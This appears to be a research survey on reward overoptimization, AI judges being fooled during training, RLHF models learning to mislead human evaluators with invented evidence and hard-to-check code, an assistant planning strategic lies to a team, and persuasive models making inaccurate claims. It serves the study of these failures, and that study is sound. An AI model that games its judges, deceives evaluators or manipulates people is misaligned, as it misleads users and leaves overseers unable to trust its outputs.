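People are too slow to score every output that a training run produces, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives as the reason for using a reward model. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. This took thousands of hours, or at least roughly two minutes per comparison. At that speed, one person would need about 2,000 hours to judge the 60,000 outputs that Gao and colleagues drew for each question in their largest best-of-n search.

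Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on the comparisons, then trained a language model to write summaries that scored highly. A penalty kept the language model near its starting point. They varied the penalty to produce models ranging from lightly to heavily optimized, and asked their labellers to compare each model's summaries with ones the posters had written.

Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people's preference fell increasingly far below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse. The team's final models had moved 14 to 18 nats from their starting point, while the overoptimized model whose summaries they print had moved 250 nats.

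This result is especially important because people judged the quality, whereas the later experiments below use a larger model, an answer key or software tests.

Tests of the reward models found flaws that a search could exploit. For posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, the smaller of two reward models preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end about two thirds of the time. The larger one did so only a quarter of the time, but it was worse at rejecting a summary that consisted of the post's title repeated twice.

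ROUGE, an older and cruder automatic score, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. When the researchers picked the summary with the highest ROUGE score from up to 2,048 candidates, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

### The overoptimization curve

Tracing the rise and fall in detail would have taken far more human ratings than Gao and colleagues could afford, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then searched for answers that a smaller model scored highly and measured the real gain with the gold model.

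The gain follows a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the average gold score, counted from zero at the start, then

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n

R = d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning

The researchers fit a and b separately for each method. The a term is the early gain, and the b term is the loss that builds up as the search continues.

R peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − 2b·d for best-of-n and a − b − b·ln d for reinforcement learning. Setting R to zero gives the point where further search has cancelled all the earlier gains.

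| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/4b | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain gone at d = | a/b | e^(a/b) |
| KL divergence at that point | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

(A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For best-of-n, the distance depends only on the number of draws, and the formula given earlier follows from a short argument. Rank all the answers that a model might give by score, and let u be the share that score lower than a particular answer. Keeping the best of n draws multiplies that answer's probability by n·u^(n − 1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers kept. Because ln u averages −1/n over those answers,

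KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With 1,000 draws, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, so d is 2.43.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws. The gain disappears at d = 4, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million draws. Someone who picks the best of a few thousand outputs may pass the peak but will rarely lose the whole gain.

Reinforcement learning can lose the gain much sooner. When Gao and colleagues applied no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew in proportion to the steps. If quality peaks at step 100, then according to the formula it falls back to its starting level by about step 270. The reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so it would give the developer no warning.

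Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the model being trained hardly affected the timing of the peak, which came at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Researchers usually attribute this exploitation to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which training shifts the answers away from the kind the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this shift makes the reward model's estimates inconsistent, meaning that no amount of data of the old kind would correct them.

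Performance also declines without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on a fixed set of human comparisons. Performance, as judged by GPT-4, rose and fell in the same way, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted it well. Models allowed to move far from their starting point often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

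The gold model is a weak point in the original measurement. It came from the same family as the models it tested and may share their errors. If it does, real people would start to disagree with the score sooner than the curves suggest. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### How much more human data buys

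A developer can put off the peak by collecting more comparisons, but the returns diminish very quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the attainable gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget, the furthest that the search may move in nats.

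They reach this by treating the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so a search can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. On average, that answer is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. A search limited to K nats can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies. The first limit uses the same arithmetic as picking the best of many advertisements, with answers people have compared in place of ads an audience has seen.

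When the number of comparisons, M, is the limit, the gain is proportional to √(log M), so doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power. If 1,000 comparisons support a certain gain, twice that gain takes about a trillion comparisons, which would cost about a trillion dollars at Lambert's estimate of one dollar per human judgement.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and values of M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, but log M accounted for almost as much, 99.0%. M itself accounted for only 57%. If the gain grew with log M, doubling it would take M² comparisons, or a million in the example instead of a trillion.

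Further tests favoured the square root for the two larger reward models. But going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, so the experiment never came near a doubling under the proposed law. The fourth power is therefore an extrapolation, although the slow growth is well supported. The law has also not been tested with human comparisons or with actual training, since the experiment only selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written.

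For a developer deciding when to stop, the law suggests a KL budget of about log M. With 300,000 comparisons, that is at most 12.6 nats, and less if many of the comparisons are irrelevant to the question at hand. Searching further cannot raise the attainable gain, and it gives the reward model's errors more opportunity to do harm. The law does not predict how fast quality then falls.

### How quickly AI judges failed

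Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, which introduced the fooled fraction, provides the most direct figures for AI judges. It paired eight judges with two small models in training, which initially solved 33% and 61% of the school mathematics problems. The judge read a problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was right. The score depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

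The table lists all 12 pairings, ordered by how long each took to reach a fooled fraction of 0.5. AUC measures the judge's quality before training, as the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Each training step contained 64 answers, so the number of attempts is 64 times the number of steps.

| Judge (parameters) | Model in training | Judge's AUC | Steps until half-fooled | Attempts | Plateau |
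|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 1,200 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 0.5B | 0.74 | 19 | 1,200 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 1.5B | 0.68 | 21 | 1,300 | 0.97 |
| OLMo-2 (7B) | 0.5B | 0.83 | 25 | 1,600 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 0.5B | 0.84 | 26 | 1,700 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.5B | 0.70 | 30 | 1,900 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 1.5B | 0.81 | 37 | 2,400 | 0.65 |
| Llama (3B) | 0.5B | 0.76 | 39 | 2,500 | 0.83 |
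| Llama (8B) | 0.5B | 0.84 | 44 | 2,800 | 0.67 |
| Llama (3B) | 1.5B | 0.70 | 46 | 2,900 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 1.5B | 0.87 | 90 | 5,800 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.5B | 0.89 | 192 | 12,300 | 0.37 |

The 192-step figure is an extrapolation. Only one of the four runs in that pairing reached 0.5, at step 119, and the other three ended after 150 or 250 steps. With a threshold of 0.3, which every pairing passed, the range shrinks to 13–49 steps, or about 800 to 3,200 attempts. The better judges therefore began to fail only somewhat later than the worse ones, but they failed much less completely.

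All of this happens very fast in calendar time. The study's 42 training runs used about 67 GPU-hours in total, or roughly an hour and a half each. At that rate, training half-fooled the weakest judges in about 15 minutes of computing.

The judges' approval grew without a matching improvement in the mathematics. In one pairing, the share of answers to unseen problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, but average accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. Under the weakest judges it fell sharply, from 33% to 9% in one case and to 2% in another. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found a curve in which quality first rises.

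Wang also trained both models with the true answers as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress when they provided the reward. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, and may have needed longer training.

The answers that fooled the judges were fluent and looked ordinary. Of the 220 that Wang's study classified, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. In most pairings, the answers that fooled the judge were shorter than the wrong answers it rejected, so the models had not just learned to write longer answers.

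### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

Researchers disagree about what determines these speeds. One account is that the ability gap between the judge and the model in training matters most. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debate as a remedy, supports this account. Its researchers trained a Google Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model against a weaker, frozen judge, Flash Lite. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge, and learned faster when they weakened the judge further.

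Weakening a judge also makes it worse at judging everything, however capable the other model is. The result therefore fits the rival account equally well, in which the judge's own quality determines how fast training exploits it.

Wang tried to separate the two accounts by comparing pairings for which they predict different results. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, in both parameters and measured skill. If a judge's lead protects it, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. Instead, training half-fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner, and its plateau was twice as high. A second such comparison gave the same result.

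These comparisons count against the gap account, but the full set of 12 pairings is inconclusive. The time to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3 had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the judge's AUC and 0.15 with the gap, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is none. Both estimates are so uncertain that either correlation could be zero. The plateau did correlate with AUC (−0.69), but even there Wang could not show that AUC is a better predictor than the gap.

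The study's design makes the gap hard to distinguish from the judge's AUC. Wang calculated the gap by subtracting a fixed amount for the ability of the model in training from the judge's AUC. With only two such models, the gap and the AUC mostly rise and fall together. The study also hardly tested the case that worries people most, in which the judge is clearly weaker than the model in training. Only one judge was smaller than that model, and it solved nearly as many problems.

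A judge's AUC on ordinary answers is also only a rough guide to its resistance. The 1B OLMo judge and the 3B Llama judge had nearly the same AUC on the 0.5B model's answers, but the Llama judge lasted twice as long. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the plateau ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo, so a developer can't infer a judge's resistance from its size.

### Wrong answers that several judges accept

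In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. The judge's acceptance rate on unseen problems rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

Because the writer and the judge were the same model, Zhou also scored the wrong answers with a frozen copy of the original judge. Its false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%, a fooled fraction of about 0.7. The increase took at most 1,024 attempts (two rounds of 128 questions, with four answers per question), about as fast as the weakest judges in Wang's experiments failed. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge still accepted far more answers than were correct, but training hardly changed the gap.

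Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, telling the model to answer without working through the problem so that there was plenty of room for error. Acceptance can exceed accuracy only if the judge passes wrong answers, so the difference between them can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason first, it got 84% right and the difference shrank to 9 percentage points, even though the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

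A stricter panel helped less than it would have if its judges had erred independently. Zhou showed the wrong answers to Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges and counted an answer as accepted only if all three passed it. The panel passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, and the later figure averaged 65% over three runs. In the first of these runs, 581 wrong answers got past all three judges, compared with about 497 if their errors had been independent.

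The model had never trained against the Llama and Gemma judges, so it had found errors that look right to judges in general. Training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 41% to 73%. The resulting model also fooled a larger Qwen judge not used in the training.

This failure doesn't happen in every run. Zhou repeated the original experiment with Gemma as both writer and judge, using five random starting points. Acceptance rose sharply in three runs, without any gain in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. Testing a judge with only one run could therefore make it look safe by luck.

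Selection alone can do similar damage. In a programming test, Zhou drew 16 programs per problem from a small model and kept one that the same model approved when acting as judge. By the formula above, this search is only 1.8 nats. With one draw, the judge's approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 points. With 16 draws, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

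### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that telling the judge to solve the problem itself before giving a verdict did little when it could see the candidate's answer, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, that rate fell to 1.2%, even though the candidate's answer remained visible.

This method, commit-first judging, works because a wrong answer passes only if the judge has made the same mistake, so the false acceptance rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate on those problems. In a stricter version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer at all. When Zhou used this version's verdict as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

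That ceiling gives only limited protection under a long search. Suppose that a judge gets 7% of problems wrong, and that training teaches the other model to give the judge's answer to every problem. Only 7% of the model's answers are then wrong, but the judge accepts all of those, so its false acceptance rate is 100%. A weak judge gives even less protection. In Zhou's programming test, the smallest judge became slightly easier to fool when it committed to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs an answer that the judge can check for a match, which rules out most of the open-ended writing that developers train on human approval.

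Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, looked for the method in eight widely used AI evaluation packages. None of the 24 relevant judge set-ups used it, and nine included instructions for the judge to solve the problem with the candidate's answer in view, which is the version that failed in Zhou's test.

Gozel then had Claude Sonnet 5 write short programs in 12 rounds of eight, keeping the two best after each round. Half of a program's score came from tests available to the search and half from a frozen judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate set of tests showed whether the program really worked.

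One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. These programs merged intervals such as 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. The failure appeared in the first round of eight, so little search was needed to find it. The writer and the judge seem to have started with the same misreading of the task.

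Commit-first judging cut the number of such programs to zero in both runs. On a second task, reading durations written as text, it raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution to that task was wrong, and in one run the programs settled at exactly that solution's level of correctness.

A cheaper judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did far better on the interval task without committing first. Only 4 of the 96 programs in its run scored highly but failed the hidden tests. Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times and checked the solutions against the hidden tests. Haiku solved the interval task all three times, Opus solved it once, and neither solved the duration task. This supports the view that a judge's competence at the task matters more than its general ability.

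Gozel recommends this check, which cost pennies, for predicting where commit-first judging is safe, but with three attempts per task it is a very rough guide. If Opus's true solve rate on the interval task is only one in three, it would commit to a correct solution in both runs only one time in nine, so the clean result there may be partly luck.

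## What happens to human judges when messages are optimized against them

People are too slow to judge every answer in a training run, so researchers who test human judges optimize answers against a stand-in, such as a reward model or a simulation of human choices, and show people only the result. This measures how well tricks that work on the stand-in carry over to people. It can't show how a person's judgment declines over successive attempts, because the person takes no part in the optimization.

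Experiments of this kind are rare. *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) screened 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an AI model err. It found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people who use such models, though its automated screening may have missed some.

### Wrong answers before and after RLHF

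The most direct test comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could tell when a person had accepted something false. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote a short Python program to solve a puzzle. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, an average of 34 per puzzle.

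The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models.

For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the evaluators correlated with each other (0.63).

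The human judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dropped 10 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers after a trial phase, for reasons such as low accuracy or carelessness. They paid more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 on question answering.

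For each comparison, the evaluators judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF. They didn't know which version had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| Task and reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Fooled fraction | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, raters' verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% | 0.41 | 42.9%, 58.5% |
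| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 0.44 | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but the share of answers people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the later version did not simply face harder questions. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

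Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline, since the readers used their full three minutes for both versions. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the decline wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

The size of the decline is less certain. The sampling method left roughly 100 questions in each set-up that both versions got wrong. With one verdict on each answer, a rise of 24 points would be uncertain by plus or minus 13 points or so, and the fooled fraction of 0.41 could be from about 0.2 to 0.6.

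### What the misleading answers had in common

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained version often did it badly. It might cite something irrelevant, or start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the model argued consistently for one answer and supported it with plausible statistics or well-chosen quotations. Its faulty reasoning was also harder to spot. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of figures the model had made up.

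The trained model's faulty programs tended to pass the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first one. One of the trained model's programs passed all of the evaluator's tests but failed 73% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same puzzle failed only 42% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easy to find.

The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its code was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the model was good at passing.

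In both tasks, training removed the signs of error that a person can check quickly but left the errors. The answers that fooled Wang's AI judges also looked ordinary.

Wen and colleagues ran a control in which the reward depended on true correctness, and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than before. The arguments for wrong answers were often unconvincing because the reward did not favour good explanations. The control therefore indicates that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused most of the earlier rise in false acceptances.

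### A challenge to the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the question-answering model could rarely have learned to answer correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them off after 482. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

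Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, with the score rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

When they reinstated the cuts and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original pattern may depend partly on an old model or on the wording of its instructions. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real raters often can't check a long source either, though their paper does not mention it.

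The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It casts much less doubt on the measurements of the human evaluators, who had the full passage and still accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the wrong answers that remain after a better training run.

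A high false acceptance rate would also matter less in that case. If half of a model's answers are wrong and people accept 46.7% of the wrong ones, about 23% of all answers are both wrong and accepted. If only 28% are wrong, that share falls to about 20%, even if people accept 70.2% of the wrong ones. If half were still wrong at that higher acceptance rate, the share would be about 35%. The harm from a fooled judge therefore depends on whether training can also find correct answers, which is hardest on tasks that are too difficult for the model.

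The programming result has a similar weakness. About a third of the puzzle descriptions were cut short, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that this limit encouraged dense code. The reward depended only on two automatic tests, so it gave no credit for code that people found hard to read. The unreadable style that hampered the evaluators may therefore be a side effect of the length limit.

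Some other features of the study make it hard to know how far the figures apply elsewhere:

- The evaluators had little time. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,800 words, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. People without a time limit had supplied the answer key, so longer checks would presumably have caught more errors.
- The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, with about 7 billion parameters. Current models get far more of these questions right, but they may also argue better when they are wrong.
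- The search never consulted the evaluators. Training on their own verdicts might have found tricks that suited them better, though it would also have given them more chances to notice a trick.
- There were only two measurements, before training and after it. The fooled fractions can't show when the decline began or whether it had levelled off.

### Steering people with a model of their choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) shows more clearly how a search can succeed without testing on its targets. The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict how people choose in simple games. They then froze this network and trained a second algorithm to influence its choices. They tried the second algorithm on people only after this training.

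In the first game, a participant repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the algorithm decided which squares would pay, trying to make the participant prefer a particular one. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't make its target pay more often.

The algorithm assigned rewards to the target square when the participant was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the participant was unlikely to choose that one, so few people saw the other square's rewards. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. The frozen network had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so about three quarters of the effect carried over to people.

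The accuracy of the stand-in mattered a great deal. The researchers had also trained an algorithm against Q-learning, a standard computer method for learning from rewards, but the target's share was only 58.1% when they tried that algorithm on the network that imitated people. Someone searching against a poor model of human judgement may therefore find tricks that work on the model but largely fail on people.

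In the second game, participants pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The algorithm controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and received no information about the person playing. It placed more of them late in the game, when people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the average of 9.5 when the order was random.

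The third game tested whether the algorithm could exploit trust. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units of money and could invest some with the algorithm. The investment tripled, and the algorithm decided how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once the participant was investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 participants than a second algorithm, trained to share the gains fairly, earned from another 155.

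These games measure influence over choices, not acceptance of false statements. Preferring one of two equally rewarding squares isn't necessarily a mistake, and participants had only cents at stake. But the algorithm trained entirely on a simulation, for at least 100,000 rounds, and could steer strangers from their first game. The number of attempts a person has faced can therefore greatly understate how much search has gone into fooling them.

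### A misleading assistant in a team

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to teams advised by an AI assistant. They put 75 university students into 25 teams of three, and each team answered 25 trivia questions. After the team discussed a question, each member divided a set of points among the three people and the assistant according to how much they trusted each answer. The team's score was the number of points its members had given to whoever was right.

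For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. In the last 15 rounds, it chose when to give a wrong answer by weighing the immediate damage against the trust it would lose. When it lied, it sided with the team's most accurate member so far if that person was also wrong.

The assistant planned its lies using one of two models of how trust changes. For 12 teams, it used a formula from psychology that counts an adviser's past successes and failures. For the other 13, it used a neural network trained on how people had assigned points. Scores were lower than in the honest rounds with both models, but the drop was statistically significant only with the neural network (p < 0.01, against p = 0.12 for the formula). The neural network also did significantly more damage than the formula (p < 0.05).

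Some of this damage would have occurred without any planning, because a team also loses points when it trusts an assistant that has become less accurate. The study had no assistant that gave wrong answers at random, so comparing the dishonest rounds with the honest ones does not separate this effect from the effect of planning. The comparison between the two planning methods is therefore better evidence that a good model of people helps an attacker, although it rests on only 25 teams.

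The teams saw the correct answer after every round, so they were not fixed gatekeepers. They gave the assistant's answers fewer points as it made more errors, a trend that was clear with the neural-network version (p < 0.001). Musaffar and colleagues concluded that the distrust came too late to prevent significant harm. Outside a trivia game, people may wait months to find out that advice was wrong, or never find out, so they would have less chance to adjust.

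### Training a model to persuade

Persuasion experiments are much larger, but they usually measure how far opinions move, not whether people accept something false. A person can change their mind about a policy for good reasons, and many political questions have no agreed answer. Estimating a false acceptance rate from a shift in opinion also requires knowing how close people were to changing their verdict.

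Suppose an evaluator accepts any answer that seems more than 50% likely to be right. If its confidence in wrong answers is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, half of them pass. An argument that raises its confidence in each wrong answer by 13 percentage points lets 63% pass. The fooled fraction, meaning the share of previously rejected wrong answers that now pass, is 0.26. But if the evaluator's confidence in wrong answers is always either 10% or 90%, the same argument changes no verdicts.

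Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these experiments. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

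The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, a language model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This is best-of-n sampling against a model of real people's reactions. Choosing the best of 12 drafts shifts the distribution of each reply by about 1.6 nats of KL divergence from the language model's unselected output.

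For two open models, this selection increased the change in opinion by 2.3 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. With commercial models, selection added only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

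Accuracy fell further when other changes made the models more persuasive. When a newer version of GPT-4o was given the most persuasive instruction, which was to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the study. In these conditions the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. Participants therefore saw between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with about one across the study.

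Models that made more claims were more persuasive, and they also tended to get more of those claims wrong. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A search for persuasive replies can therefore produce many errors even if the errors don't help.

The results also give little reason to think that participants noticed the errors and resisted. The model that made things up was 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But nobody asked or paid the participants to find mistakes, whereas Wen's evaluators had a clear task and a bonus.

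Training models to imitate persuasive conversations worked less well than selecting for persuasiveness. Training the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations hardly changed how persuasive they were, and it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. So training on persuasive material doesn't always reduce accuracy.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with a model or a person. The models moved opinion by about 13 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

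| Persuader | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. They then received eight more hours of coaching with a tool that showed how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said instead. Their results improved by about one point, which could be chance. The feedback was of little use to people with about 20 conversations each, though a reward model could use such feedback across tens of thousands.

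The AI's lead came from the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write replies of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, it did no better than the coached debaters.

This advantage might not carry over to all kinds of review. An evaluator reading a finished report doesn't have to keep up with a conversation, though long reports full of claims could still take too long to check.

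Even at full speed, the AI didn't persuade everyone. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. The AI also influenced actions as well as survey answers. In a separate trial, it raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional fundraisers who also worked by text.

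Changes of opinion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) questioned participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. This fading gives evaluators little protection, because a wrong answer only has to seem convincing until they give a verdict.

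## Updating the gatekeeper while the search continues

The owner of a gatekeeper can update it during the search. Retraining a reward model or rewriting a checklist can stop tricks that used to work, so the searcher has to find new ones. How often the owner needs to update the gatekeeper depends on how fast the search works.

### A model of the update interval

Suppose the search wears away half of the gatekeeper's remaining resistance in every period of length H, the half-life. Starting from zero, the fooled fraction after time t is

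h(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/H)

It reaches 0.5 at H and 0.75 at 2H, then creeps towards 1. Now suppose the owner updates the gatekeeper every T, and each update returns h to zero. The average over one interval is the area under the curve divided by T. The area under 2^(−t/H) from 0 to T is (H/ln 2)(1 − 2^(−T/H)), so

average h = 1 − (H/(T ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−T/H))

If T equals H, this is 1 − 1.44 × 0.5, or about 0.28.

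| Time between updates | Just before an update | Average, full reset | Average, half reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| H/4 | 16% | 8% | 21% |
| H | 50% | 28% | 52% |
| 4H | 94% | 66% | 83% |

The last column assumes that each update undoes only half of the damage. If h is e just before each update, it is e/2 just after. When T equals H, the remaining resistance halves before the next update, so 1 − e = (1 − e/2)/2 and e is two thirds. Compared with full resets, partial resets increase the damage by the largest proportion when the owner updates often.

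The model gives only a rough sense of scale, because several of the AI judges in Wang's experiments levelled off well below 1 and the half-life can change after an update. Training half-fooled Wang's weakest judges in about 1,200 attempts, or 15 minutes of computing. To keep the average at 8%, a developer would have to update such a judge every 300 attempts, or roughly every four minutes. In that time, one of Stiennon's labellers could compare about two pairs of summaries. Unlike someone filtering spam, a developer can halt the attempts by pausing training while people catch up.

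### Frozen and continuing feedback

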